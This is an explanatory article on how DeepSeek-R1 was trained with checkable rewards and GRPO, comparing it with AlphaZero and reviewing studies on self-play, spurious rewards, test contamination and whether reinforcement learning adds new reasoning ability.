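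During *Nature*'s review of the paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They said they had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model might therefore have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. The researchers added that they had not intentionally included such text in the final phase of pretraining.

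This admission does little to support the charge about o1. DeepSeek says the base model's training text ends in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview in September. If that date is right, the web pages held answers from older models such as GPT-4o, which did not write o1's long chains of thought. The base model could have learned facts and ordinary worked solutions from those answers, but not how o1 reasons.

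Later stages of training offered more opportunity to copy o1. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of sample solutions, which could in principle have come from o1. Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero produced them and that human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 then made them easier to read. Nobody outside the company can confirm this without the data. R1-Zero is harder for DeepSeek's accusers to explain, because it came close to o1 in mathematics without any such examples to imitate.

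Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, told *Nature* that he could not completely rule out that R1 had been trained on OpenAI examples. But other laboratories' replication attempts suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Tunstall's argument removes the main reason for suspicion, which was that R1 seemed too good for a company to have built without OpenAI's help, but it cannot establish what DeepSeek did. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, does not settle the matter either, because it repeats DeepSeek's own statement about the base model's data.

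Huang and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt that distillation explains R1. Their model remained far behind o1-mini even after training on tens of thousands of solutions from OpenAI's models, and they warned that the teacher's ability limits what a student can learn this way. R1, however, matched the full o1. DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's outputs to save some effort, but R1's ability probably came mostly from reinforcement learning.

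### What DeepSeek published and kept back

In January 2025 DeepSeek published much of what OpenAI had left out. Its report gave the formula for GRPO, the rules for computing rewards, the prompt it used to train R1-Zero and an outline of R1's four training stages. DeepSeek also released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six smaller models, so anyone could run them and read complete chains of thought. The report also described failed attempts, which could spare other groups the same experiments.

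DeepSeek's disclosures still had large gaps. Interconnects called the missing training data "absolutely crucial" and regretted the lack of detail about the reinforcement learning software. DeepSeek explained that the reward added a score for a correct answer to a score for keeping to one language, but it didn't say how much weight each carried.

The *Nature* version, published eight months later, added the hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) and a description of the training software. It also broke down the reasoning questions by subject: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek had left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. For about 7,700 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, it had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generated new tests. It then discarded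 tests that rejected known correct solutions and selected those that exposed faulty solutions.

A competitor reading the January report would have seen R1-Zero score 71.0% on AIME with one answer per problem, just short of the 74.4% that OpenAI had announced for o1 in September. A later version of the report revised R1-Zero's score to 77.9%. But the January version already put R1-Zero ahead, at 86.7% against 83.3%, when each model's answer was the most common of 64 attempts.

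According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the referees, thought that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". That is a fair description of the method, but DeepSeek published only a sample of its data and released code for running the finished model, not for training one.

| | AlphaGo Zero | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Published | Named only as reinforcement learning | Published |
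| Reward | Published | Withheld | Rules published |
| Network design | Published | Withheld | Published |
| Training data | Self-play generates it | Withheld | Description and a sample |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Trained weights | Withheld | Withheld | Released |

DeepSeek was more open than DeepMind in one important respect, since it released the trained model. But repeating AlphaGo Zero's training from the paper needed fewer outside ingredients. Self-play generates the training games, so anyone who wrote the code and had enough computing power could produce the data. Repeating R1's training also requires tens of thousands of questions with reliable answers, and a base model comparable to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek released the base model's weights, so the questions were the main thing other groups had to rebuild.

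## How a checkable reward trains a model, step by step

Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero needs a supply of questions to train on, because the two training loops use results differently to update a network's parameters.

### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, predicts the result for the player about to move, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

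During training, the program runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play. It favours moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to positions with a high v. The program then counts how many simulations went through each available move and divides these counts by the total to get a second list of probabilities, π. Moves that turn out well get more simulations, so π is usually a better guide to good play than p.

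The program picks moves in proportion to π, playing both sides until the game ends. The rules then settle the result, z, which is +1 for every position where the eventual winner was to move, −1 for the loser's positions and 0 for a draw. Each position becomes a training example, with π as the target for p and z as the target for v. Silver and colleagues combine the two targets in a single formula, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

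l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. If the player lost, it is 1.44.
- −πᵀ log p measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. Suppose that 600 simulations went through one move and 200 through another, and that the network had given each move a probability of 50%. The term is then 0.69. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network had given them 75% and 25%, as the search did.
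- c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters, θ, multiplied by a constant, c. It discourages very large parameters, which tend to make a network fit its training examples too closely.

After each adjustment, the program uses the improved network in its next searches, which then produce better targets. For Go, DeepMind made 700,000 adjustments, each based on 4,096 positions, and the program played 21 million games against itself in 34 hours. After eight hours, it had surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol.

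AlphaGo Zero's loop also included a test match. The best network so far generated the training games, and a new network replaced it only if it won at least 55% of the games in the match. AlphaZero dropped the test and always played with its latest parameters, so programmers copying the method had less to build.

### R1-Zero's loop

At each training step, R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 answers. The model picks its words partly at random, so its 16 answers to a question differ. In mathematics, a right answer earned an accuracy reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The model also earned a format reward for using the required markers, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives the two rewards equal weight.

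A reward of 1 means little on a question that the model nearly always gets right, and a great deal on one that it nearly always gets wrong. DeepSeek's algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) allows for this by comparing each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the 16 rewards are r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

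An answer with a positive advantage did better than the model's average on that question, so training should make it more likely. An answer with a negative advantage should become less likely. To do this, GRPO adjusts the parameters to increase the average, over the group, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability the model now gives answer i, divided by the probability it gave that answer when it wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it even more likely does not increase the formula's value.

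The limit matters because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and spread them over 16 updates. By the last update, the model had moved away from the version that wrote the answers. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set a very loose limit, with ε at 10, so a good answer could become 11 times as likely before the limit took effect. The limit never applied to bad answers, because its lower bound was −9 and a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. DeepSeek's researchers found that a tighter limit stopped many tokens from contributing to the update, while too loose a limit could make training unstable.

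The last term, KL, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the term's weight. DeepSeek used a small β, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. The model could therefore change a great deal over the 10,400-step run, as long as it changed gradually.

### Sixteen answers to one question

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and consider only the accuracy reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero, so when only a few answers are right, each of them gets a larger push than each wrong answer does.

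| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every accuracy reward equals the mean, so accuracy gives no answer an advantage. The model then learns nothing about how to solve the question, however much computation the attempts took. The format reward can still differ between answers, but it only teaches the model where to put its markers.

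The loop therefore depends on how often the model already succeeds. If it solves a question with probability q, a group of 16 answers contains at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶. R1-Zero started with a success rate of 15.6% on the 2024 AIME. At that rate, about 93% of groups would contain a right answer, so the model would learn something from about 30 of the 32 questions in a step. At a success rate of 0.1%, under 2% of groups would contain one, and about 60% of steps would have no right answer among all 512.

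The real figures are less favourable, because 15.6% is an average. A model usually solves some problems often and others practically never, and the ones it practically never solves contribute nothing to training until it has improved on the others. The 15.6% was also measured on a separate test, the 2024 AIME, and the training questions could have been easier or harder.

### R1-Zero's progress

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with a marked jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Some of the improvement therefore came from letting the model write more, although a longer limit would hardly have helped a model that had not learned to use the extra length.

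On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the model's accuracy on the three easiest of the five levels reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on the fourth level and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest. Because the base model could already solve more than half of even the hardest problems, almost every group of 16 answers would have contained both right and wrong ones.

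Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" also came to appear five to seven times as often in the model's answers. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. The reward formula did not include these words. However, the answers also grew much longer, so some of the increase would have happened anyway, and the counts do not show that reconsidering more often led the model to solve more problems.

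### Why Go does not run out of useful games

A game of Go ends with one side winning and the other losing, even in the first training games, when both players move at random. So AlphaZero's network got examples of winning and losing positions from the start, before it had any ability. Chess and shogi also allow draws, but AlphaZero learned both from random play as well.

In self-play, a Go program's opponent is the same network, so the program wins about half of its games however strong it becomes. R1-Zero's questions stayed the same as the model improved. When a model solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 sampled answers are right in 44% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The developer then has to find harder questions with known answers that the model sometimes reaches.

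AlphaZero also got more information from each game than R1-Zero got from each answer. Its search provided a target for every move, including the losing side's. R1-Zero got one score for an answer that could be tens of thousands of tokens long, and GRPO applied the same advantage to every token. If the model made a mistake, noticed it and still reached the right result, training made the mistake more likely along with the correction. The useful steps stood out only over many answers, because they appeared more often in the right ones.

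A developer can make early success more likely by choosing the form of the questions. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple-choice, with four to eight options. A model that guessed at random among eight options would still get at least one right answer in 88% of its groups. But a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, guessing almost never works, so a model must already be able to solve some of the problems, as R1-Zero could because of its pretraining.

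### Why a fixed check is easy to copy

DeepSeek scored about 5.3 million answers while training R1-Zero. Human raters spending one minute on each would have needed almost 89,000 hours. A program that compares two numbers can do the same work with negligible computation, and anyone who knows the rule can write it. Running code against tests takes longer, but DeepSeek did it while the graphics processors were generating other answers.

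The usual alternative to human raters is a learned reward model, a second neural network that predicts their judgements. A group copying the method would have to gather data for this model, train it and probably retrain it as the main model changed. DeepSeek needed 66,000 pairs of ranked answers to train the reward model it used to make R1 more helpful in general conversation. Two groups that build reward models separately will also score the same answer somewhat differently. A fixed check will almost always give both groups the same reward if they use the same question and known answer, much as two Go programs will identify the same winner.

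A team copying the method has one fewer network to train with GRPO than with PPO, the older algorithm. PPO normally needs a value model, usually about as large as the model being trained, to judge unfinished answers. Judging them is especially hard with long chains of thought, since the model being trained may later discard what it has written so far. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its estimate of what to expect. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO needed a change to one setting to come close to GRPO, and that setting's default value in most open-source software gave considerably worse results. A team that started with the standard tools could easily have concluded that the whole approach worked poorly.

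Checking answers is easier than obtaining questions to train on, so several groups have tried having the model write its own questions.

### Self-play for language models

The most direct way to bring self-play to language models is to let them play games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward was the result of the game. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 44.5% on eight reasoning tests, up from 34.0%, although the training included no mathematics questions. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also worked less well, as one would expect if it helps to have an opponent that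 improves.

The gains were uneven, though. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by only two points. Poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, so the other two games added little. Such simple games also limit how much a model can learn. Once both players play tic-tac-toe perfectly, every game is a draw, and they can learn nothing more from the results. On the 2024 AIME, the small Qwen model improved from 9.6% to 19.7%, still far below competition standard.

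*Absolute Zero* uses no prepared questions. Instead of playing a game, one model alternates between two roles, a proposer that writes programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task involves a short program, its input and its output. The solver is given the program and either the input or the output and has to work out the other, or it is given several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Running the code provides the correct answer, so no human has to supply one.

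The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, s. It is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise. This rule gives no reward for exactly the tasks from which GRPO would learn nothing, and it favours harder tasks among the rest. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks to keep earning its reward, so it plays the same role as the improving opponent in Go.

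This training raised the average score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on questions from people scored 48.6%. In mathematics alone, the self-trained model scored 39.1% and the best model trained on human questions scored 45.8%, so good human questions still had an advantage in their own subject. Larger models gained more, with an improvement of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

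It is less clear that rewarding the proposer caused the gains. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeats the experiment with a model that still wrote its own tasks but was rewarded only for solving them. It scored 48.0% in mathematics and 55.0% in programming, compared with 47.7% and 56.9% when the proposer was also rewarded. Most of the benefit evidently came from practising on tasks with a reliable check, and little from learning to set better ones.

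CompassPlay's method rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver's parameters in the same direction as a set of reference problems would. It scored 1.5 points higher than the Absolute Zero reward in programming and 2.7 higher in mathematics. The mathematics lead is uncertain because the result varied by about three points between runs, and there were only three. The method also relies on 32 existing mathematics problems with solutions, which brings back a little of the human data that Absolute Zero had removed.

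Mathematics questions in ordinary language are harder to generate, because no program can be run to get the answer. R-Zero, a method from 2025, takes the solver's most common answer as the correct one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran it for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, but after the tenth it was 11.6 points below its starting point.

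Many of the generated questions had become impossible to answer, some because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. In a sample from the first round, 76.5% were valid, but by the fifth round only 39.5% were. R-Zero keeps questions on which the solver's answers disagree, because disagreement normally indicates suitable difficulty. But unanswerable questions also produce disagreement, so the filter increased the share of invalid questions, and only 28% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. The questions had also become repetitive, with three types making up 60% of a sample.

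Li and colleagues trained the solver to reject faulty questions and penalised the proposer for repeating itself. With these changes, the model scored 5.8 points higher after ten rounds than at the start. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the examples of valid and faulty questions, so the trained model was not entirely self-taught.

A perfect check does not prevent this kind of decay. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof. A proposer wrote practice theorems to help a solver with 3,323 difficult target problems. When the proposer's reward depended on the solver's success rate, it eventually wrote long, contrived theorems, over 80% of which joined several statements with "or". The solver proved these at the rewarded rate and its proofs were valid, but practising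 on them did not help it with the target problems. Leaving the proposer untrained avoided this, but the solver soon mastered everything the proposer could write.

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a guide that scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. They estimated that their method would eventually solve 7% more of the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning. The guide itself added little, raising the estimated final solve rate from 65.5% to 67.1%. After 200 rounds, their model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion. That comparison favours the small model, which had practised on these same problems throughout and generated over six million proofs, while the large one had four attempts at each. The method also solved almost 10% of the problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, which is better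 evidence of progress.

Other groups have taken the idea beyond mathematics and programming, with mixed results. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that works with images improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds and was still improving after five. The models in *Dr. Zero* (2026), which learned to answer questions with a search engine, peaked within about 50 steps and gained little or nothing from later rounds. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks that involve several apps, and a program checks the state the model leaves them in.

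*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveys such work and finds that most of it stays in fields where a program can check the answer. Self-play may eventually let others copy the method without collecting questions, but it has not removed the need for a check. It has also yet to match R1-Zero, which gained 62 points on AIME using questions that people had prepared. The gains in these self-play experiments are mostly between 2 and 13 points, on much smaller models.

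## What the pretrained model contributes

The largest difference between AlphaZero and R1-Zero is that AlphaZero started from random weights, while R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. AlphaZero learned to play well entirely from its own games, so its skill must have come from DeepMind's training method. R1-Zero's success doesn't prove that reinforcement learning produced its skill at mathematics, because the base model may already have had that skill but used it unreliably.

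DeepSeek's researchers gave some support to each view. They concluded that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which suggests that training mainly brought out that potential. But *DeepSeek-R1* also says they skipped human examples at first because they expected unrestricted reinforcement learning to encourage "novel reasoning capabilities".

Anyone copying the method needs the recipe, a supply of questions and computing power. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, rather than creating them, they also need a very good base model.

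### What a base model can solve in 256 attempts

A test score normally counts one attempt per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so it also counts problems the model solves only rarely. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare base models with the same models after RLVR. If training only makes solutions the base model can already find more frequent, the base model should catch up when both get many attempts, whereas a trained model that has gained new ability should stay ahead.

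The mathematics tests compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other groups had trained further. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

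Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and followed its progress on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on first attempts but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so some rare solutions disappear. This explains only part of the drop, because even when the researchers made the trained models' word choices as random as the base model's, the trained models could still solve fewer problems.

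On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The pattern was similar in programming, where the trained model solved 20 problems in a block of about 50, and its starting model solved all but one of those 20.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely the more attempts it gets. On AIME, with its 1,000 possible answers, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had 25 that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, the model had produced at least one sound chain of thought. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain correct answers in programming, where an answer has to pass a set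 of tests.

These results are good evidence that short training runs mostly improve reliability, but weaker evidence about usefulness. Somebody who gets 256 answers to a mathematics problem still has to pick out the right one, and an examiner can do that only with the answer key. The base model's 69% would therefore be of little use to a person with a new problem, while the rise from 10% to 28% is a real gain. *DeepSeek-R1* compared R1 with o1 mainly on single attempts, so DeepSeek needed to improve reliability to catch up.

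Pass@k cannot prove that an ability is absent. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A language model also gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually solve every problem, and no training would count as adding ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on practical numbers of attempts. Pass@k can show how rare a solution was before training and whether training made it more common.

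The length of training may also matter. Yue and colleagues stopped at 450 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence on both sides. A small Qwen model learned to solve 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In a separate run, progress seemed to have stopped, but 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even by a lenient count meant to exclude gains from better formatting.

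### Random rewards

If a base model already has an ability, even a bad reward might bring it out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a series of increasingly useless rewards. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, its score had risen by these amounts:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
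| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though they carried no information about mathematics. Spurious rewards like these nearly always left scores almost unchanged or lower on Llama models and on OLMo2, an open model from Ai2. The OLMo2 models improved significantly only when the reward depended on the correct answer.

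Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code to work through problems, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those answers were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, at least about 90% of answers contained code. At the original accuracies, a rise from 65% to 90% would lift the overall score by about eight points. The increase in code therefore accounts for well under half of the 21 points, unless training also improved the answers in some other way.

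The consistent effect of random rewards is also odd, since they should push the model in every direction equally. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on each update. Clipping can strengthen whatever the model already does often, which for Qwen2.5-Math happened to be useful.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From that portion alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

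Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The exam results in *Spurious Rewards* fit this account. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points, but on the 2025 AIME, which postdates the model's training data, spurious and weak rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

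Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much worse when the question came in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent progress in mathematics was the models getting used to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related complaint about several papers of this kind, arguing that a model trained to reason should at least beat the score its base model gets with a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no further training.

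Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that spurious rewards can help even without contamination, so memorised tests may not explain the whole effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards on OLMo-2 with prompts made of random tokens, which cannot trigger recall of any particular question. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the instruction alone seems to elicit behaviour that training can then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the competing explanations and calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

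Ai2 later used the effect to test for leaked questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that random rewards did not improve a base model whose training data Ai2 had cleaned of test questions. Random rewards had also failed to help the earlier OLMo2 models in *Spurious Rewards*, which weakens this evidence.

Correct rewards still did best in all of these comparisons, and on clean problems they were the only rewards that worked. But many early studies of R1's method used Qwen models and MATH-500, so they probably made the training look more powerful and easier to copy than it was.

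### Why Qwen improved where Llama stalled

Base models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

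Countdown needs little mathematical knowledge, so Gandhi and colleagues looked at how the models approached the problems. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned approaches that were failing. It set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen these strategies only if they appear in successful attempts, and they rarely appeared in any of Llama's answers.

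To test this, the researchers first trained Llama on sample solutions, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that contained these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Sample solutions with wrong final answers worked just as well if they showed the habits. Samples padded to the same length with meaningless filler did not help, so the benefit did not come just from writing more. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen and reworked to emphasise the habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

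This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two finished models, which differ in many ways, because the researchers closed the gap by changing one model. But it covers only small models and one game. *Olmo 3* describes a similar effect in mathematics. Ai2 compared two versions of its base model that were trained on different data late in pretraining, and the choice of data determined whether reinforcement learning led to longer, more complex reasoning.

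Yue and colleagues found base Qwen models re-examining their own work on hard AIME problems without reinforcement learning. This casts doubt on the claim in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1-Zero's "aha moment", in which the model stops, writes "Wait, wait" and reconsiders, emerged from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's base model may have already picked up this habit from human writing, and the training may have made it much more common.

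### Problems the base model never solved

Several research teams report that training can produce solutions the base model never finds. This is hard to explain under GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. The most common example from 2025 is ProRL, an unusually long training run. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL improved a model's ability to solve puzzles on which the base model had done poorly, but its large, mixed collection of training problems makes it difficult to tell what the model learned or why.

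Sun and colleagues therefore used a single kind of problem that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots in a factory into a new, small programming language. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and after about 100 steps they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, after which its success rate rose sharply and ended at 100%.

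A programming solution can earn partial credit by passing three tests out of ten, but an AIME answer is either right or wrong. Another option is to mix in easier questions, which *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found effective when the model never solved the hard ones.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the reinforcement learning used problems slightly too hard for the base model, those with 11 to 14 operations. Earlier studies could therefore disagree because they chose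 different problems, since standard mathematics tests resemble material that models have seen in pretraining.

A second experiment in the same paper gave the models problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed when the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, but at 1% it succeeded even on the hardest problems.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) recorded how a new problem-solving method develops. They pretrained a model on the individual steps of a symbol puzzle, then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a single symbol. The harder strings needed more steps than the model had room to write. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve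 such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine several steps into one. The researchers checked these shortcuts with a program and found that most were valid. The shortcuts did not develop properly when the pretraining data contained the same steps scattered rather than in sequence.

The result also held when Qwen3-4B, a real language model, was trained to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for step-by-step work, while the model before training rarely solved any with 1,024. The base models in both experiments could already do every step, so training taught them new ways to combine the steps rather than new facts.

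*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues more generally that better performance on simple sub-tasks can add up to solutions the base model practically never produced. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 35% of the time.

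Among practical tasks, the best evidence comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a model with 27 billion parameters learned to write precise, testable statements of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model and its starting model both solved 256 of the 300 test problems. The trained model alone solved another 33, and the starting model alone solved one. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. However, the starting model had already been trained on examples, which may have reduced the variety of its answers, so this is not a comparison with a plain base model.

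Results for models that use search tools are less convincing. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 100 questions that required one search to build on another. After training, the model solved five questions that it had previously failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that it had previously solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search model did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. But 16 attempts is too few to show that the base model can't catch up, because the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds.

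Two other papers support the sceptics. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with ordinary RLVR, and pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points. It rose by 9.8 points when they also provided a stronger model's solutions to a few problems at the edge of each model's ability. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned to reason only forwards or only backwards did not learn the other strategy during reinforcement learning, but a model that started with both learned when to use each.

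*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of the limit, with criteria announced in advance. It uses problems from atmospheric and environmental science in which a familiar formula stops working. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide grows in proportion to its concentration only for small increases. For a doubling, the simple formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre instead of the correct 3.71. Before training, two Qwen models had 19 such cases between them that they never got right, and reinforcement learning fixed only three. The base model's success rate over 64 attempts predicted very well which cases training would fix. A few worked examples before reinforcement learning improved accuracy by 61 points.

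Ran and colleagues also changed the numbers in problems and found that only about half of the programs behind the base model's occasional right answers still gave the correct result. The others had been right by coincidence. A base model that solves a problem once in hundreds of attempts may have done so by chance, so pass@k can overstate what the model could do before training.

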